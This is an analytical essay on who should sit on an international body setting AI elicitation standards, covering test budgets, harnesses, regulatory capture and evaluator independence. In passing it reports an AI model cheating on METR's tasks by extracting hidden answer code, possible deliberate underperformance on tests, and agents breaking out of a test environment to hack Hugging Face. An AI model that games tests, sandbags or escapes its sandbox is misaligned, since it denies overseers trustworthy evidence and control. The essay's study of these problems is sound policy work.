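# Who should sit on an international body that sets AI elicitation standards

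## What an elicitation standard decides and who gains from it

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes red lines on artificial intelligence as capability thresholds, fixed in advance, beyond which development must stop. A treaty could turn such limits into international law, for example by banning anyone from building a model that can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help. Inspectors have to test for that ability because they cannot identify it from a model's code, and the result depends a good deal on how hard they try to bring it out.

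Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. Testing that stops short of what a model can do is called under-elicitation, and it understates the model's capability. A treaty with a red line would therefore need an elicitation standard, a written rule on how much elicitation, and of what kind, a test must include before its result counts. It would also need a committee, the technical body, to write and revise that rule. Experts who serve as individuals, delegates of states, and people from the companies that build the models all have a claim to the seats.

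No treaty of this kind was in force in early October 2026, and the technical body is a proposal. Instead there is non-binding guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union issued jointly in July 2026. It is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It does not cover tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which account for much of the worry about dangerous capability.

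The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code calls for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match what potential misusers could do. To apply this provision, someone still has to decide which methods count as state of the art.

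### From a red line to a test result

A capability trigger is a measured level of capability at which a treaty duty or ban begins. The amount of computing used to train a model is an easier measure for lawmakers to use. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But the EU chapter's lead drafters warned that this threshold may soon stop distinguishing the most advanced models, since hundreds of models may pass it within a few years.

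Training compute also doesn't account for what users do with a model after training. Elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute. With skilled elicitation, a model that stays under a compute limit may therefore perform like one well over it.

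Developers already use capability triggers in their own promises. In a call for research proposals from early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments", under which a company agrees to act if a model reaches a stated threshold, perhaps by pausing the training of stronger models. Open Philanthropy worries that evaluations are not mature enough to support these commitments.

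Barnett and Thiergart break the usual test into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safer stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, a response agreed beforehand takes effect, such as a halt to training or release. Success is fairly good evidence of the ability if the task was sound and the answer had not leaked. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have missed the prompt, tool or budget that would have brought the ability out. A capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is, in the words of *Frontier Lag* (2026), "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

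How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the danger. Where the danger is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation if they get more access than the public, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Adequacy is harder to justify where a model might cause harm on its own initiative, because evaluators have no human attacker to compare themselves with and must come close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify a claim that they have done so, not least because a model might underperform on purpose.

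### What the standard has to fix

An elicitation standard would have to settle at least these points:

- The computing budget. Models work in tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write, and testers cap how many a run may use.
- The number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent tries has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.95^10), and about a 92% chance in fifty. The standard must also say whether the model learns that a try has failed.
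- The harness, which is the software around the model during a test that supplies tools, memory and instructions.
- Further training. Testers may fine-tune a model on the kind of task in question to draw out more. Somebody else may fine-tune it to do worse: Open Philanthropy lists as an open question how easily a developer could degrade a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without detection.
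- Safeguards. Testers can leave a model's refusals in place, try to break them, or ask for a version without them. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for access with safeguards off.
- Cheating. A model may reach the right answer by breaking the rules of the test, and the score has to treat that somehow.
- The stopping rule, meaning the point at which testers may give up and record that the model cannot do the task.

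The token budget alone can change a result substantially. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of cyber task, in skilled human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. A trigger set at eight hours would be met under the larger cap but not the smaller one. Individual runs at the larger budget are inexpensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run under a 50-million-token cap cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

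A larger token budget does not always raise scores. On a set of medical questions, every model that UK AISI tested had levelled off within the usual budget. Scores also depend on how testers spend the tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was right, and in another only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark where the paper studied it. Being told about errors helped most on two of them, one of expert knowledge and one of software engineering. A treaty would have to choose between these conditions, and the choice ought to depend on the danger being tested for, because a hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may not find out for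 weeks.

When to stop testing is probably the hardest part of a standard to specify. On its cyber tasks, UK AISI finds that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If the success rate is still rising when testers stop, their score is only a lower bound. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would let testers stop once extra compute no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. The security company Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This measure could support a cheaper rule, under which testers stop when the cost per success is lowest. That rule would suit a threat from criminals who limit their spending, but an intelligence service with one valuable target would keep spending well past that point.

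A standard can also lead testers to overstate what a model can do, if it lets them tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. A treaty would then ban a model for an ability it does not have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks unseen until the final run.

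### Two tests with several answers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, encountered the cheating problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

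METR worked out the horizon in three ways. The last two columns below add two imaginary treaty triggers.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 50 hours | Trigger at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | not crossed | not crossed |
| nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | crossed | not crossed |
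| successes | over 270 hours | none given | crossed | crossed |

With a trigger at 30 hours and cheating counted as failure, the best estimate is below the threshold and the upper end of its interval is above it, so the treaty would also have to specify which one counts. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator can stop at that judgment, but a treaty with a ban attached needs a definite answer on whether the trigger has been met.

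There is also no single correct way to score cheating. A stolen answer is no evidence of ability if the trigger concerns long software projects, but if it concerns hacking, getting past the test's protections is rather close to the ability the treaty is meant to catch. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the testers' choices.

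The other example is about the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no bearing on weapons or hacking, so it illustrates only the mechanism. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maintainer, ARC Prize, gives the model's results on two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 80%, Astra would have been banned only if it was tested with the Provider Adapter harness.

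A rule about spending would not have closed that gap, because the higher score cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Nor would a rule about reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with effort set to "none", but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on the setting. ARC Prize defends both harnesses on the ground that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same plain interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. Readers sometimes confused the two. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

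OpenAI had already argued for the settings that raise its score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that retained reasoning and condensed histories lifted Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The technical case is reasonable, since customers use the model with those settings on, but OpenAI made it when a high score was good publicity. If a high score triggered a ban, the company would have strong reason to prefer the plain harness, and it could defend that choice with ARC Prize's respectable argument about fair comparison.

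### Who gains from a lax or a strict standard

A standard is lax if it requires little elicitation and strict if it requires a lot. The difference amounts to roughly a year of AI progress. UK AISI estimated, from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. Going from a horizon of 2 hours to one of 14 takes a little under three doublings, or about thirteen months at that pace. This estimate is rough, and the trend is steeper at larger token budgets. Still, it indicates how much progress a committee could allow or block by changing one number in an annex, without moving the treaty's red line.

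A lax standard most obviously benefits a developer whose model is close to the trigger, because the developer can keep selling it. The developer's home state also benefits through taxes, military and intelligence uses of the model, and any lead the country has over others. This gives the state a motive for national capture, which means bending a standard to favour its own companies or security interests.

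A rival developer may have the opposite interest. If its own models are well below the capability threshold, a strict standard can hold back the market leader without affecting them. If its own model is due to be tested next, it would prefer a lax standard, or better still a selective one, with a test harness that elicits more capability from the leader's model than from its own. An established company may also welcome expensive testing that a newcomer could not afford. Rival states have much the same incentives regarding one another's companies. A state that is behind may want strict tests until it catches up and lax ones afterward.

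Groups that want earlier restrictions, whether out of fear of a catastrophe or for other reasons, also gain from a strict standard. It brings the ban forward without reopening the treaty. These groups may be right about the danger, but they still have a stake in the result. A technical body that listened only to them would misjudge some models, just as one that listened only to developers would.

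### Independence, conflict of interest and capture

Independence means that nobody with a stake in a finding can instruct or punish the person who makes it, or block the finding itself. A member of the technical body could be independent of companies, states and funders, each to a different degree. In METR's test of Sol, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

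A government AI institute is free of that influence but subject to another. UK AISI argues in *Early lessons* that third-party evaluators are often seen as legitimate because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. But UK AISI is itself part of the British state, and it says that state evaluators serve national security, among other things. The influence of funders is easier to overlook. Open Philanthropy's call, which sets out firm views about catastrophic risk, offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for work on evaluations. A researcher who depends on such grants may be independent of companies and governments but still hesitate to publish a finding that the funder would dislike.

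A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could sway a member's judgement on a matter before the body, such as shares in a tested company or the hope of a job there. The conflict exists whether or not the member gives way to it, so a committee full of conflicted members may still decide well. A body is captured when the parties it is meant to constrain steadily turn its decisions towards their own interests. This can happen even if no member has declared a conflict.

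In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) set out an economic account of regulatory capture. He argued that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping competitors out. They tend to get their way because each company has a lot at stake, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. One of his tests examined weight limits for lorries on American state roads in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, and tighter where lorries competed more closely with the railways. An elicitation standard is a similar technical number, so capture could loosen or tighten it.

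In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013) complain that scholars diagnose capture on thin evidence. They require anyone who alleges it to state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. The accuser must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

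For a technical body, the measure of the public interest would be the effort a real attacker could make. Some developers already use this measure in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that ties the resources for elicitation to those of the people it is guarding against. If a treaty required the standard to match the effort of, say, a criminal group with a million dollars, outsiders could check later versions against that requirement. By Carpenter and Moss's test, OpenAI's July post about ARC-AGI-3 is lobbying and falls well short of capture. OpenAI acted with a clear purpose, and ARC Prize now reports results under settings like those the company asked for. But ARC Prize still reports results from the plain harness too, and it is hard to argue that the public knows less than before.

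*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (James Kwak, 2014) describes a form of influence that would be hard to detect with this test. Kwak argues that financial regulators can come to see the world as the industry does without any bribe or bargain, because they lean towards the views of people they identify with, people whose standing they admire and people they meet socially. He expects this to matter most where the right policy is hard to determine on the merits, as it surely is for elicitation. Evaluators and developers often come from the same few workplaces, so a committee might settle on a modest token budget because everyone its members respect regards a larger one as unrealistic. A committee from circles that expect a catastrophe soon might find an enormous budget just as obvious. Neither committee need have heard from a lobbyist, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture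 without evidence of intent.

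## Where the expertise sits today

Today, people can legitimately test an unreleased model only if they work for the company that trained it or have its permission. The people with the most practice at elicitation therefore work for frontier developers, for government institutes that have agreements with them, or for a few small evaluators that the developers give access to. A treaty could give others a right of access, but its first technical body would have to draw on people who learned elicitation under the current arrangement.

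### Developers and government institutes

The leading developers employ thousands of people, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Most of them do other jobs, so that figure is only a very loose upper limit on how many can elicit well. Some of the skill carries over from one company's models to another's. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed so they wouldn't interfere with the tests (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). An expert from one developer could presumably help set tests for a rival's model. But the exchange covered released models and mostly tested how they behaved rather than how much they could do when pushed.

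In 2024 UK AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Its automated tests took a few days, while a full examination with human experts could take several weeks. At the time, AISI also wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes, internal policy documents and model variants with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which summarises OpenAI's own account. The institute could also read models' intermediate reasoning, and the two sides met every week. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed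 within one business day. Both agreements are voluntary, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, so the access depends on OpenAI's continued willingness to provide it.

State testers have highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm that developers mostly lack. UK AISI often needs this information to work out how a model could contribute to an attack. A standard that has to match the effort of a real attacker would also depend on it.

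Government testers outside Britain and the United States seem to have less access to unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the only government bodies OpenAI listed as having tested its models before release were the British and American ones. Testers in Singapore or China may be just as skilled, but they have probably had less practice on unreleased American models. China has strong models of its own to practise on, though its developers don't always publish what they do. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing before release in the documentation for v3.2, a December 2025 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, in which case China has expertise that an outside selection committee would struggle to find.

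### Independent evaluators

METR, the group that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, is the evaluator with the fullest public record. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and in late November 2026 its website named 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership. Its first large institutional grant came only in 2024, when a donors' collaborative raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the think tank RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

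METR also has unusually wide access. For a risk report published in May 2026, this included the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Probably few people at any one of those companies have seen the best internal models of the other three.

OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute also names Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, and Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and METR's staff have worked on model variants without the usual safeguards. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly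 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, but it mainly measures how well models do the work of particular industries rather than dangerous capabilities.

Demand for people with this expertise is likely to exceed supply. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A treaty's technical body would recruit from the same small organisations as the audit firms do.

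### What outsiders can learn, and what they need access for

Much elicitation know-how is public. UK AISI has released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, and METR has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at very large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Anyone can read about the main techniques, including in guidance from the international network of institutes. Outsiders can also practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can train these models further and remove their safeguards, a step Transformer calls trivial. A university group with enough computing power could learn most of the skills needed for elicitation this way.

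An outsider can't learn how a particular closed model was trained, which matters because a model does best with the tools, memory and formats that its developer prepared it for. For instance, an outsider testing Sol before its release would have had to guess at the two settings that OpenAI later used to raise the model's ARC-AGI-3 score. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may now see, depending on the evaluation. The list includes checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, and discussions with the engineers responsible. With all of that, an assessor can tell whether a low score reflects the model or a badly chosen harness, which is often impossible with only the public interface.

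Developers also have an advantage in computing budgets, because they can run full evaluations on their own machines. METR makes up part of the difference with what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers.

Time is another constraint. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers have demanded very short turnarounds from outside evaluators. A tester with a few days can run the automated suite but is unlikely to work out why the model failed.

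Pay very likely matters as well, since a nonprofit or a ministry has to compete with companies that have billions to spend on staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps as one reason to keep an oversight body out of government. They don't estimate the pay gap, and it doesn't seem to deter everyone. METR says it has recently recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, so at least some evaluators enter the field without first working for a developer.

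Outsiders on the technical body could write much of a standard, because rules on counting attempts, describing the harness or holding back unseen tasks need no inside knowledge. Judging whether a given token budget or harness is adequate for a model that finished training last month is harder. For that, the body would need somebody who knows the model, or a right to question people who do.

### Ties between the groups

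Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it "overlaps heavily" with developers' staff and contracted evaluators. They also cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, which found that many evaluators share professional networks, social circles and ideas about AI risk with developers' employees. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described among financial regulators, but nobody has shown how common it is among evaluators. Neither claim includes a count of people who have moved between developers and evaluators or institutes, or of those who still hold shares in a former employer.

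METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. An expert from METR would therefore be financially independent of the developers but not entirely of governments.

Other evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI pays its assessors in funding or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the result, according to a second-hand summary by Stan Ventures. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work, although Anthropic has said publicly that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is now one of OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI had considered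 buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a press report relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Philanthropic funders tie evaluators to each other and to campaigners. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that the donors behind many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that lobby for evaluations. Those groups are in effect arguing for more work for organisations that share their donors. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a record from a rather unreliable aggregator, METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also backed SecureBio. These funding links don't tie evaluators to developers, but they could make a committee favour stricter standards.

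The need for access may be a stronger tie than any of these. METR, which has perhaps the strictest funding rules in the field, took no payment for its investigation of an OpenAI security incident in the summer of 2026. Yet according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and its partner later said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

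Evaluators who depend on developers for access can still criticise them. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review its argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic kept talking to METR about further work. But one developer's tolerance of one bad review is weak evidence of what would happen if the verdict triggered a ban.

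### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote interface. In an embedded assessment, they get access closer to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic.

The next assessment came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's partner in the work was Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI. OpenAI planned for two days on site, but this grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more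 complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR and Redwood ran what appears to have been a separate pilot at OpenAI over the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

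In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and his company spoke of "editorial independence". Later that month the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation but leaves open how it should work.

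The argument over publication began almost at once. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. But to judge the risk, readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret, such as how it trained the model.

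OpenAI's staff were drawn into the dispute in October, when the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, embedded evaluators will find it harder to learn from them.

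On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (another nonprofit evaluator) and Goodfire. The table lists two of them alongside the earlier engagements.

| Engagement in 2026 | People and time | Access | Publication | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | one person, three weeks | internal systems | METR included the findings in its own risk report | METR; Charnock and colleagues |
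| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot, July–August | one researcher from each | code, documents and some technical staff; escorts and OpenAI devices | broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions | Reuters |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face incident, July–August | three people, six days | transcripts; no queries to the model involved | full report, with OpenAI's redactions | Reuters; Charnock and colleagues |
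| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | six people, four months | selected models, checkpoints and training data; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet | two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi; Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | six weeks | selected models, test results and pre-approved researchers | nothing public on internal-only models | thezvi; Mother Jones |

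An unusual clause in Apollo's agreement bars its team from publishing what they learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. METR's assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed.

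Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. thezvi agrees, although he welcomes the agreements as a start. They seem to be right about the access, since an employee studying similar questions wouldn't need the company to choose which colleagues they could talk to. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, with a longer engagement for Transluce planned for early 2027, so the terms may improve.

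To protect trade secrets, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An organisation with 25 technical staff would then have to divide its team among companies. This would make it harder to repeat the breadth of METR's risk report, which covered the internal models of four developers at once.

### How many have no tie to a developer

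There is currently no reliable way to count the people qualified to evaluate AI. Nobody certifies AI evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for doing so exist yet. The field also doesn't agree on what a qualified evaluator would have to know. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Without a list of qualified people, nobody can tally their past employers, shares and job offers either.

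A partial count gives 31 people who work for organisations with access to unreleased models but are not employed by a developer. These are METR's 25 named technical staff and Apollo's six at OpenAI, some of whom may not specialise in elicitation. UK AISI would add more, perhaps more than all the nonprofits together, and CAISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Redwood would add others. A worldwide total in the low hundreds seems plausible, but that is a guess.

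Counting ties other than salary shrinks the number quickly. An unknown share of these people have worked for a developer or own stock in one. Everyone at METR benefits from the free tokens. All 31 belong to organisations that need a developer's permission for an important part of their work, so none would remain if that alone were disqualifying. Government testers are in much the same position while developers grant them access voluntarily. Some researchers, for instance in universities, have no ties to developers, but they have learned elicitation on released and open-weight models. A technical body of fifteen could probably fill its seats with capable people whom no developer pays, but it would have great difficulty finding fifteen who have also tested the newest models and don't need a developer's goodwill to do so again.

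## The case for experts serving in a personal capacity

A member who serves in a personal capacity sits as an individual and takes no instructions from a government or an employer. The two AI panels closest to the proposed technical body, one at the United Nations and one in the European Union, appoint their members on this basis, as does the scientific board attached to the treaty against chemical weapons. None of the three writes elicitation standards, and their supporters argue for independent scientific advice in general, so applying that argument to a technical body extends it beyond what they claim.

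### Fact, bargaining and speed

The argument begins with the claim that how much a model can be made to do is a question of fact. With a given token budget, harness and scoring rule, a model either breaks into the test network or doesn't, whatever the tester's nationality. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the nominees for the UN panel in February 2026, he similarly promised "an authoritative reference point" and a scientific body that doesn't serve any country's interests, according to the UN transcript.

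The case also rests on the premise that members under government instruction bargain over facts. Suppose a delegate's ministry has told her to protect a national company. She can't accept a larger token budget just because a colleague shows her a run in which it changed the result. She has to ask the ministry, which may agree only in return for a concession on something else. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific credibility depends partly on the freedom to present evidence that governments find uncomfortable. He adds that experts who are completely cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them.

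Finally, individuals who take no instructions can follow the evidence and revise their conclusions quickly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that expert working groups publish a report every half-year, with an update six months later and special reports when something urgent came up. A draft would go out as soon as the working group itself approved it.

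The first premise covers only part of what a technical body would do. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, all three time horizons were calculated correctly, and the choice between them depended on how a treaty ought to treat cheating. Deciding which attacker a test should imitate is also partly a decision about how much risk to accept, and computer scientists have no special authority over that. Supporters of expert bodies can reply that the treaty itself should name the attacker, such as a criminal group with a million dollars. How much that group could get out of a given model would then be a factual question, though a hard one. This seems right, but no treaty could foresee every such choice, so the experts would still make some of them.

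### How the UN chose its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best-documented attempt to keep AI experts independent of national and commercial interests. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system can't serve. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

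According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then sent a list of 40 names to the General Assembly.

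The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent, the Inquirer reported.

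Ukraine objected to one person, the expert whom Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about him because of his links to Russian institutions and his role at a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Other members have official ties too. Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Three members are research partners in a programme that Canada's IDRC runs with the British foreign ministry.

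Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The UN's list identifies them:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

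Guterres told reporters that all members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". That is accurate if it means that no employer may instruct them, but a research director at Meta is not independent of Meta in the ordinary sense of the word. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating the panel, though it would allow the whole panel to come from twenty companies.

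The list has another weakness as a template. None of the 40 short biographies includes a post at UK AISI, CAISI, METR or any other organisation known for testing unreleased models. The UN wanted a range of disciplines and regions, and its members include professors of philosophy and physics and a Nobel Prize-winning journalist. A technical body would need many more people who have spent months trying to get a model to do something it appears unable to do.

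### How fast the panel has worked

The panel has worked quickly. Its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute, and they first met on 3 March. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, with a comprehensive one to follow in 2027. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summaries, has an assessment cycle of six to seven years, according to Oweke.

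On 21 September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The attack had become public only two months earlier. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* also reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on AI the same day. Guterres noted the call for states to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would be close to the body this argument requires.

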